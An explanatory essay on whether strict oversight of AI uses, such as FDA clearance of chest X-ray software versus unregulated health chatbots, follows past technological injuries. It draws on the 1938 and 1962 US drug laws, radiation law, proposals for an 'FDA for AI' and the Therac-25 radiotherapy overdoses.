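# How past technological injuries shape which AI uses get strict oversight

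## What strict oversight is, and what it would mean for it to follow past injuries

Governments oversee some uses of artificial intelligence (AI) much more closely than others, and many of the rules behind this difference were written before the AI existed. In the United States, for example, a company must get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, before selling software that marks suspicious spots on a patient's chest X-ray. A company whose chatbot discusses the same patient's cough, weight loss and smoking history in text may need no permission.

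*Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported one such clearance in September 2026. It allows the firm DeepHealth to sell software that helps radiologists find lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities on chest X-rays. DeepHealth used the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is similar enough to a device already on sale. Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market this way.

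ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, went through no such process. Users can upload their medical records and connect fitness apps. Many people were already giving the chatbot their test results and asking about symptoms, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). The San Francisco radio station KALW (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and OpenAI states in its terms that ChatGPT Health is for neither diagnosis nor treatment, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Martin argues in *AI in Medicine*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, that the product's real purpose nonetheless includes diagnosis from symptoms,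 so the FDA should already be acting against it as an unregulated device.

The FDA's decision to enforce its device rules against software that doctors use depends partly on whether the software analyses medical images. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA presentation from March, describes a program that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the rules against this program, but it does intend to enforce them if the same program analyses the scan to produce the findings.

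One explanation for such contrasts is historical. Legislators wrote or tightened many of the laws on drugs, radiation and aircraft after people got hurt, and AI used in those fields is subject to those laws. An AI product that resembles nothing with a record of injuries is subject to no such law, however many people use it. This explanation is plausible, but it may seem so only because almost any regulation has some accident in its past. To test it, we need to define strict oversight clearly and consider what else might explain the pattern.

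### Forms of oversight

Strict oversight legally requires a company to obtain approval, clearance, a certified assessment or something similar before it sells or uses a product, and backs this with continuing checks and penalties. Most AI products face weaker oversight. The main forms of strict oversight differ in how much a company has to prove before people use its product, and to whom.

Liability after harm is the loosest form of oversight. A company can release a product without anyone's permission, and a court decides afterwards whether it must pay for harm. AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, came to the US market this way. Lawsuits followed, and after the widely reported suicide of a teenager who had been talking to one, lawmakers and regulators began to look harder at the products, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. California passed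 a law on companion bots in October 2025, so liability is no longer the only check there. Kaminski points out in the law-review article *Regulating the Risks of AI* that liability has the advantage that a lawsuit can compensate the injured person, which rules that apply before sale usually do not.

Disclosure laws require a company to tell the public or a regulator something about its product, but leave the company free to sell it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Developers don't need official approval of their protocols before selling a model. In the European Union, chatbot providers must tell people that they are dealing with a machine. This duty remains in place despite this year's delays to the EU's AI legislation, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary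 by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Under self-certification, a company checks its own product against legal requirements, signs a declaration, and is responsible if the declaration is false. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, will use self-certification for most of the uses on its high-risk list, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. The Act's main duties apply to these high-risk systems, but a 2026 amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One reason was that companies had no technical standards to certify against. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). So in late 2026 a company can still sell CV-sorting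 software in the EU without certifying it under the Act.

Third-party assessment requires an outside body to check a product before the company can sell it. Under European medical device law, most software that informs a diagnosis, including AI, already needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to inspect products. The AI Act will add its own duties for AI in these products from 2 August 2028.

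Where the law requires approval before sale, the regulator itself examines the evidence, and the product stays off the market until the regulator accepts it. DeepHealth's X-ray software went through a lighter version of this process, called 510(k) clearance. US lawyers reserve the phrase "premarket approval" for a heavier procedure that the FDA applies to the riskiest devices and that usually involves clinical trials, but a device that needs 510(k) clearance also can't be sold until the FDA grants it. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

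The EU AI Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

This order is only approximate, because an agency can trade one form of oversight for another. The FDA runs a pilot called TEMPO in which companies skip authorisation before sale while they collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. The agency has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more post-market monitoring, which collects evidence of a product's failures once people are using it. A firm that meets a strict standard once and has no further contact with the regulator may face less oversight than a firm that must report every failure.

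### Path dependence

An injury can explain why a rule began, but it cannot by itself explain why the rule still applies, decades later, to software that nobody had imagined. Explaining that also requires path dependence, in which early decisions limit later ones because laws, agencies and standards built for one problem are hard to replace.

Laws are hard to amend. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which changed the US definition of a medical device to exclude certain kinds of software, including some that advises doctors. The FDA can reinterpret that definition but cannot amend it. It issued draft guidance on the change in 2017 and 2019, and final versions in 2022 and January 2026. The latest version gives language models more room in radiology, but software that analyses images directly is still a device, as the researcher Bill Lotter told Carey in *LLMs in radiology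 may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. The EU did reopen its AI Act within two years of publishing it, though much of what it then did was postpone parts of it.

Agencies also have fixed jurisdictions. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, concerns devices because that is what the agency's device centre regulates. General chatbots fall outside its scope, although Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Officials also tend to use methods they know. Many device makers build on large models from other companies and cannot see inside them, so the FDA has suggested that the model's developer could file information with the agency in confidence. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, compared this to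 drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule may want to keep its recipe secret but the FDA still needs to know it. Borrowed methods bring what Kaminski calls "policy baggage". Regulators who adopt the methods of risk regulation from other fields also take on its weakness with harms that are hard to count, and its tendency to try to fix a technology before asking whether anyone should use it.

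The third support is the money firms have spent on compliance. A company that has paid for clearance and hired record-keepers loses part of that investment if the regulator drops the category, and it may prefer that newcomers pay the same costs. Companies outside the category invest in staying out. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. Both groups have designed products around the existing boundary, so moving it would cost them money.

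A rule can become hard to change in this way whether it began with an injury, lobbying or a sound estimate of danger. The claim that AI oversight follows past injuries therefore has two parts, one about how the rules started and one about how they lasted. Evidence about how they lasted is not evidence that they started with injuries.

### Present risk

The natural standard of comparison is present risk, the harm that one should expect now:

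present risk = number of people exposed × chance of failure × severity of the result

The chance is per person over a fixed period, and severity must be measured in a common unit, such as years of healthy life lost. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Invented product | People exposed per year | Chance of a harmful failure | Healthy years lost per failure | Present risk (years lost per year) |
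|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray software, cleared | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 100 |
| The same software, had nobody checked it | 200,000 | 1 in 250 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Symptom chatbot, no clearance needed | 20 million | 1 in 50,000 | 0.5 | 200 |

A chatbot user is fifty times less likely to be harmed than a patient whose X-ray the cleared software reads, but the chatbot does twice as much harm in total because it has a hundred times as many users.

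An AI use is over-scrutinised if it faces stricter oversight than other uses of similar present risk, and under-scrutinised if it faces looser oversight, after allowing for the harm that the oversight itself prevents. Without that allowance, the X-ray software in the example would look over-scrutinised because it is the safer product, even though it is safer partly because somebody checked it. The fair comparison is 400 against 200, so it makes sense to treat the X-ray software more strictly. The chatbot could still be under-scrutinised, if other products with a risk of around 200 need clearance. Nobody observes the figures in the middle row, so they have to be estimated, and people who disagree about whether a product is over-regulated are often disagreeing about that estimate.

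The formula has other limits. The chance of failure may be unknown. The FDA has said, for example, that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. Severity is easier to score for a missed tumour than for a job application that software wrongly rejects. The formula also leaves out benefits, such as the help a chatbot may give someone who would otherwise have seen no doctor.

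Regulators' own measures of risk can leave out how many people use a device. The FDA's discussion paper proposes to grade generative AI medical devices on two axes, clinical significance and autonomy, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). On those axes, a device with a thousand patients could get the same grade as one with ten million.

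### Four explanations and what each would lead one to expect

If oversight follows past injuries, strict rules would appear soon after a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda, and would cover the kind of product that caused the harm. AI within the scope of those rules would face strict oversight whatever its own safety record, while similarly risky AI outside it would not. Near misses, events that could have caused injury but did not, would have little effect. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions "emerged over time in response to growing harm". That fits, although most harm in finance and climate is not physical injury, and harm that grows slowly is different from a single shock. Strict rules with no injury behind them would count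 against the claim, as would a run of well-publicised injuries that led to no rule.

If oversight instead followed present risk, its strictness would rise and fall with the product of the three numbers. Regulators would add requirements for a chatbot as its health users grew from one million to 200 million, even if no death had made the news, and would drop requirements for products that had become safe.

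A third possibility is that strict oversight follows novelty. People fear the unfamiliar, and legislators may respond to that fear. If so, the newest technology would face strict rules before it had any safety record, and the rules would relax as people got used to it. An AI tool would need clearance where an ordinary program for the same task did not.

The last candidate explanation is that organised interests decide which uses get strict oversight. The FDA's consultation on generative AI, which closed in October 2026, drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted developers to be responsible for the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Business lobbyists asked the agency not to apply the word "device" to software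 outside the legal definition (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*). Each position suits the group that holds it, but that proves little, since the group may also be right. If interests decide, we should expect final rules to favour the better-organised party even where the evidence on harm points the other way, and to change when coalitions change. As of early November, the FDA had not yet issued its policy.

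These explanations overlap. An injury is evidence about risk, so in the years after a disaster, a regulator who responds to past injuries will act much like one who responds to present risk. Lobbyists also use victims to make their case, and new technologies are often dangerous. The informative cases are those where the explanations predict different oversight, such as an old category whose products have since become safe, or a new product with many users and no publicly known victim.

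## Pharmaceuticals: how drug disasters produced approval before sale

Drug law gives the strongest support to the idea that strict oversight follows injuries. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first show the FDA that it is safe and that it works. Congress imposed the safety requirement in 1938 and the effectiveness requirement in 1962, each time within a year of a drug disaster becoming public. Yet other drugs had maimed and killed people in the same decades, and no law had followed. In the two cases that did lead to a law, the injury became a statute through roughly five steps:

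1. People suffer a harm that the public can see.
2. Investigators trace the harm to a cause they can name.
3. Somebody has already drafted a bill on the subject.
4. An agency is ready to use the moment.
5. Legislators change the bill to fit the harm.

The 1938 law followed all five, but the 1962 law mostly skipped the last, which is why a safety disaster led to a requirement that drugs be shown to work.

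### Elixir Sulfanilamide

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials seize adulterated or mislabelled medicines, but it did not require companies to test a drug before selling it. By the 1930s most people involved agreed that the Act was obsolete but disagreed bitterly about what should replace it, according to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), an article in the FDA's own magazine. The agency assembled an exhibit of harmful or fraudulent products that were legal to sell, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". It included an eyelash dye that blinded some women and a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, according to the FDA's history page *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. A replacement bill reached the Senate in 1933, four years before the disaster, but it stalled even though the injuries and their causes were known and the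 agency wanted a new law.

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against streptococcal infections. Patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. Massengill's chief chemist, Harold Cole Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous. Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was lethal.

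The first shipments went out in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients were dying. Its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. The victims were ill for one to three weeks, in severe pain, as their kidneys failed. Many were children with sore throats. Wax, in *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), puts the death toll at 105.

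The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the rest. They went through thousands of sales slips and tracked down 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after state authorities had jailed him. Of the 240 gallons Massengill had made, officials and doctors recovered all but about six, and those six caused all the deaths.

The legal basis for this search was weak. The FDA could charge the company with misbranding only because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to seize it. Walter Campbell, the FDA commissioner, complained publicly that he had to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge" and that only a new law could prevent more such deaths. The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, said there had been no manufacturing error and he did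 not feel responsible.

The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, sent Congress a report on the deaths. The report presented them as avoidable under a better law and included a bereaved mother's letter to President Roosevelt, according to *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes. Legislators redrafted the stalled bill, and Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, eight months after the first deaths.

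The new section on drugs was closely tailored to what had gone wrong. Massengill had sold an untested mixture, and manufacturers now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Wax says this moved the agency from policing drugs, mainly by confiscating bad ones, to evaluating new ones.

The 1938 Act followed the deaths, but Carpenter and Sin argue in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that a statute's arrival after a crisis does not show what connected the two. They examine the Act because scholars so often explain it with what Carpenter and Sin call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, voters become angry, and politicians respond with regulation. This narrative is a rival to capture theory, in which industries obtain the rules that suit them. Carpenter and Sin object that scholars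 believe the tragedy narrative so widely that they have hardly tested it.

The history of the 1938 Act shows why the objection matters. The bill had already been delayed for years when the deaths occurred. They led to its passage within months and changed its drug provisions, but they don't explain much of the rest, such as the rules on cosmetics, food standards, factory inspections and medical devices. The FDA's authority over devices began with this Act. The deaths could also be interpreted in different ways. Massengill's owner treated them as an accident that nobody could have foreseen, and others might have blamed one careless chemist. Campbell and the Secretary of Agriculture presented them as a failure of the law, and they had a replacement to offer.

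The agency therefore played an active part. In a later book, *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter documents how FDA officials used openings like this one to extend their influence over the drug industry and the medical profession. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a critical review of the book, describes this history as bureaucratic expansion. The history is equally consistent with an agency that had correctly identified a danger but was ignored until people died. On either reading, the same poisoning under an indifferent commissioner might have led only to a fine for mislabelling.

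### Thalidomide and the effectiveness rule

Companies sold the sedative thalidomide widely in Europe and Australia from the late 1950s. Thousands of women who took it while pregnant had babies with severe birth defects. In the United States, the 1938 Act required the manufacturer to apply to the FDA before selling the drug. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data until news of the birth defects in Europe ended the application. Ballentine credits the Act's new-drug section with sparing the country a disaster on the European scale. Some American women still took the drug because the company had given tablets to doctors as an experimental product.

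In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to provide evidence that a drug was effective, as The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* notes. This was a strange response to thalidomide, which worked as a sedative but also caused birth defects. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market in Germany or Britain.

The law required drugs to be effective because a bill with that requirement was already before Congress when the thalidomide story broke. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent several years investigating the drug industry's prices and marketing, and one of his complaints was that patients paid too much for medicines that did little. His bill had been losing support, but it passed after the news about thalidomide.

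Effectiveness matters to safety, since a drug that does nothing doesn't justify risks that a cure would. Parts of the 1962 law also responded directly to thalidomide by tightening the rules on experimental drugs and ending a system in which a drug could go on sale by default if the FDA did not object in time. But the requirement to prove effectiveness, which has shaped drug development most and accounts for today's large and costly clinical trials, came from a campaign about prices and value.

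The injury explanation fits 1938 better than 1962. In both cases, an injury determined when Congress acted. In 1938 it also determined much of what Congress required of drug makers, but in 1962 the main requirement came from elsewhere.

### Why regulators wait, and why many harms change nothing

In *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), Wansley blames a combination of administrative law and interest-group politics for delays at agencies that already have the legal power to act. A US agency that wants to write a rule must publish a proposal, respond to public comments, estimate costs and benefits, and be ready to defend the result in court. These tasks require information that doesn't yet exist for a new technology. Firms can add to the work by flooding the agency with comments that it must answer. It is therefore sensible for the agency to wait.

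Meanwhile the industry grows, gains customers and finds political allies. By the time the agency has the evidence to justify a rule, the industry is strong enough to block it. Wansley argues that this happened with fracking and e-cigarettes. He admits he cannot prove the claim in general, and that his evidence on autonomous vehicles is only suggestive.

The FDA of 1937 had a different problem, because it had no power over untested drugs and needed Congress to grant it. Still, Wansley's account helps explain why a crisis has so much effect. It gives officials evidence they could not otherwise have gathered, and at the same time it makes an industry's allies reluctant to defend that industry. A crisis can also push policy too far. Wansley warns that one high-profile collision might turn the public against autonomous vehicles and end the chance of a safe transition to them.

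He proposes letting agencies impose a temporary moratorium on a risky new technology while they run experiments on it, after which they must either write a rule or lift the moratorium. He does not propose this for every danger, because randomised experiments may be impossible or unethical when the risk is catastrophic, and they take too long when the harm takes decades to appear.

Crises do not always produce laws, so waiting for a crisis is an unpredictable way to regulate. In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of the book *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have led to no significant regulatory change. They also point to the 1990 scheme to reduce acid rain, a strict programme that was not prompted by a crisis. The book's case studies cover oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial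 crashes that were typically followed by some change, so they are good evidence of how responses differ but cannot show how often a crisis leads to one. The responses range from cosmetic measures that disguise inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies.

Thomas Birkland, a contributor to the book, is the political scientist best known for work on focusing events. He argues that such an event does little by itself. It helps groups already organised around a cause, and attention fades where no such group exists.

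Campbell's 1937 statement listed other drug harms that had not led to a law. Dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people for years and was still doing so, cinchophen, a painkiller, had destroyed some patients' livers, and thyroid and radium preparations had poisoned people. The FDA cared about these cases and had a bill that would have covered them, so Birkland's condition was met. The elixir seems to have led to a law because of the kind of harm it did. It killed more than a hundred people within weeks, many of them children. The deaths all came from one company's product, and a laboratory could identify the poison in days. Cinchophen deaths were scattered among patients who were already ill, and a doctor could easily attribute one to something else.

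This pattern is worrying for anyone concerned with present risk, because it has little to do with total damage. A drug that killed two hundred people a year, scattered across the country, would have done more harm than the elixir but drawn less attention.

### What AI in drug development inherits

Since 1962, drug companies have had to prove that their drugs are safe and effective, whatever methods they use to gather the evidence. The FDA therefore has reason to examine AI that a company uses to produce some of that evidence, even though no AI has caused a drug disaster.

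The agency set out how it would do this in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance. It applies to AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality during laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing, or monitoring after the drug goes on sale. Examples include predicting how the body will process a drug, to reduce animal testing, and sorting reports of side effects.

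The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery, the early stage at which researchers look for promising molecules, or office work, such as drafting a submission, that doesn't affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of a study. Discovery is excluded because the legal checks come later. A molecule proposed by an AI system must go through the same animal tests and trials as one from a human chemist, so the FDA can judge the drug without judging the software. These checks protect future patients, but they don't prevent someone from using the same software to design a poison.

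For AI within its scope, the FDA recommends seven steps. The company defines the question the model will help answer, defines the model's exact role, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for the job. Risk depends on model influence, which is how much the answer relies on the AI as opposed to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong answer would be.

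The FDA gives two invented examples. In a trial of Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction, an AI model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In a factory that makes Drug B, an injectable, an AI system uses images to check how full each vial is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the AI's influence is low and the risk is medium. The agency may ask for full details of a high-risk model's design, training data and testing, and for very little about some low-risk models.

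The FDA's method is a sensible way to grade AI, and its grades come close to reflecting present risk. In judging consequence, companies should consider how severe a harm would be and how probable it is, but the number of people exposed is not part of the calculation. The FDA took the method's main concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices, another case of regulators adapting a tool they already had.

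The drug centre's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still lists the guidance as a draft, and the FDA's general AI page (2026) was still directing drug companies to that page in November. Meanwhile, the FDA published ten principles for AI in drug development with the European Medicines Agency in January 2026. In July, as Eglovitch reported, its drug centre added guidance on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical studies to its list of documents planned for the year. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on AI policy at the FDA before moving to the research contractor Parexel, told PharmaVoice (2026) that even the fastest guidance takes about a year, which she called very slow in the age of AI.

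Neither draft nor final FDA guidance is legally binding, but companies seem to treat this draft as if it were. Fakhouri told the reporter Brittany Trang that she and her colleagues had meant it to be flexible and that firms were reading it in the most conservative way possible. Their caution is understandable. A company cannot sell a drug if the FDA rejects its evidence, so even a suggestion from the agency has much of the force of a requirement. Fakhouri counted more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, most of them for cancer drugs, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

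PhRMA, the drug makers' lobby, supported the current boundary, which leaves out AI that doesn't affect safety, quality or study results. RAPS reported that PhRMA also asked the FDA to state that such AI is outside the agency's authority altogether.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Some people want to apply the drug model to AI itself, so that a company would need approval before releasing a powerful system for any purpose. Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make current AI possible, called for an FDA-style approval process in October 2026 (Shibu, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026). Markus Anderljung and colleagues had earlier proposed requiring a government licence to deploy the most advanced models widely, and possibly to develop them. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes their comparison of this licence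 to the permissions that airlines, power stations and drug makers need.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by AI Now, a research group critical of the large technology companies, makes the most detailed case from drug law. Its argument is mainly about incentives. A drug company obeys the rules because it can't enter the market otherwise, while a rich technology firm can treat a fine as a routine expense. Requiring approval also makes companies produce evidence they would otherwise have little reason to produce, and rules that apply before sale are more predictable for firms and regulators than dealing with problems one at a time. Davies and Smakman conclude that, because British regimes took shape gradually, governments can set up an AI regulator before the harm arrives and adjust it as they learn.

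Carpenter, a historian of the FDA's power, and Ezell define approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) as a licence that depends at least partly on experiments meeting a minimum standard. They think a simple copy of it would suit frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, badly. One problem Carpenter lists is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed substance at a fixed dose, whereas developers keep updating a model and other firms build it into their own products. Nobody can attach a probability to some of the harms, which makes it hard for regulators to say how much testing is enough. The risks may also spread beyond the user. A clinical trial measures what a drug does to the people who take it, and a similar trial of an AI system would not detect harm that one person's use does to strangers.

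Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson oppose the idea more broadly in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They regard licensing as part of an "onslaught" of proposed rules on algorithms. Sceptics of approval can also draw on an older argument from drug regulation. When the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and the agency is blamed, but hardly anyone can tell who would have been saved by a drug it delayed. An approval body for AI would face the same pressure to be too cautious, and the more AI benefits people, the weaker the case for such a body.

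The United States came close to trying approval for AI models in 2026. After a White House order on frontier AI, Anthropic had to take a model off the market for weeks and OpenAI delayed another, reportedly at the government's request. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called this a possible "FDA for AI" in all but name and complained that outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. That complaint is fair about this process but less so about approval in general, since drug approval has published standards and a company that fails can find out why.

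Other models are under discussion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) reported in July that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. In late October a senator released draft legislation that would give the FDA itself new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

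The 1938 requirement was practical because a test already existed. Massengill could have fed its elixir to a few animals. Nobody has a comparable test for a general-purpose AI model, which millions of people will use for purposes its maker did not plan. Carpenter and Ezell seem right about this, and an approval body set up now would have to decide without a reliable measure of what it was approving. But few drugs had gone through rigorous trials of effectiveness before 1962 either. Companies began running such trials routinely because the law made them a condition of sale. An approval requirement for AI might likewise produce the missing tests, but until it did, regulators would either block useful systems or approve dangerous ones without knowing which they were doing.

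## Radiation: how the treatment of medical images separates reviewed from unreviewed health AI

Software that looks for tumours on a chest X-ray gives off no radiation. It can do harm by missing something or raising a false alarm, but so can a chatbot that discusses the same patient's symptoms. US law treats the two very differently, possibly because X-rays burned and killed people decades before hospitals had computers.

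Legislators usually regulate a kind of product, such as machines that emit radiation or devices that diagnose disease, rather than the harm that prompted the law. The law therefore still applies if engineers later remove the original danger, or if a new product fits the legal description without ever having posed that danger.

If early radiation injuries shaped today's rule about medical image software, a chain of events should connect them. A link is documented if the historical record shows that one event led to the next, probable if only circumstantial evidence supports it, and unsupported if the only evidence is the order of events.

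### From X-ray burns to a single device centre

X-rays injured people soon after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895. Clarence Dally, who tested X-ray tubes for Thomas Edison, died of cancer in 1904 after surgeons amputated his arms. In the 1920s, women who painted watch dials with radium, shaping the brush tips with their lips, developed fatal diseases of the jaw and bone. According to the page *FDA* on the teaching site Computing Cases, people recognised radiation as a health hazard before the First World War. Yet Congress passed no general law on products that emit radiation for more than half a century afterwards.

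Congress passed the Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act in 1968, a year after General Electric disclosed that a manufacturing fault made many of its colour televisions emit too many X-rays. Nobody could identify a viewer who had been injured. The Act let the government set emission limits for electronic products and make manufacturers tell buyers about defects and correct them. Earlier X-ray injuries probably contributed to the law by making people alarmed about the televisions, but Congress was responding to the leak. The Act did not require permission before sale, so it cannot be the source of the clearance that medical image software needs today.

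That requirement comes from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Congress passed the law in response to the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave women serious and sometimes fatal infections, and to pacemakers that failed inside patients. The law sorted devices into three classes by risk and created the 510(k) route. It covered X-ray machines because doctors use them to diagnose disease. There is no support for a link between radiation injuries and the law.

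In 1982 the FDA merged its radiation and device bureaus into what is now the Center for Devices and Radiological Health. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) records that Canada combined its own two offices in April 1986. There is no evidence that an injury prompted the American merger. The merger probably mattered later, because it left a single centre to write software policy and review both scanners and the programs that read scans.

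### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. AECL installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed these accidents from lawsuits, company letters and FDA memos. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use.

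| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Hip badly damaged; died of her cancer that November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably lower than in 1987 | Needed skin grafts; survived with minor disability |
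| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysed; died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's simulation | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications from the overdose |

The Tyler overdoses happened because part of the program could miss an operator's correction. An X-ray treatment needs a much stronger electron beam than an electron treatment, because the beam has to hit a metal target that turns it into X-rays. A rotating turntable puts the right equipment in the beam's path. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that she had meant "e" for electrons, and moved the cursor up to correct it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program checked for corrections only during the first part of that time.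 If the operator finished editing within the eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The program did not check that the turntable position matched the beam settings, so the patient received an intense beam on a spot about a centimetre across.

The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a reading that indicated too small a dose. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The first Tyler patient was already getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. After the second accident, Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault and practised until he could type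 fast enough to trigger it at will. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after he told them that the typing had to be fast.

The 1987 overdose at Yakima had a different cause. While the operator set up a treatment, the program ran one routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the command to continue at exactly that moment, while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient with a light. AECL fixed the fault by giving the counter a constant nonzero value. Leveson and Turner say nobody can determine which errors caused the first three overdoses, although an FDA official thought the one at Hamilton probably had the same cause as the 1987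 overdose at Yakima.

AECL's engineers had told the physicist in Georgia that the machine could not have done what he suspected. They blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty switch, though they could not reproduce the fault, and said their repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at Yakima believed this figure, which was one reason they did not blame the machine for the striped burn on their first patient's hip.

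The Therac-25 reached the US market through the 510(k) route, which about 94% of medical devices used in 1984. Computing Cases reports that the FDA accepted the machine as equivalent because AECL had based its software on that of two older machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20.

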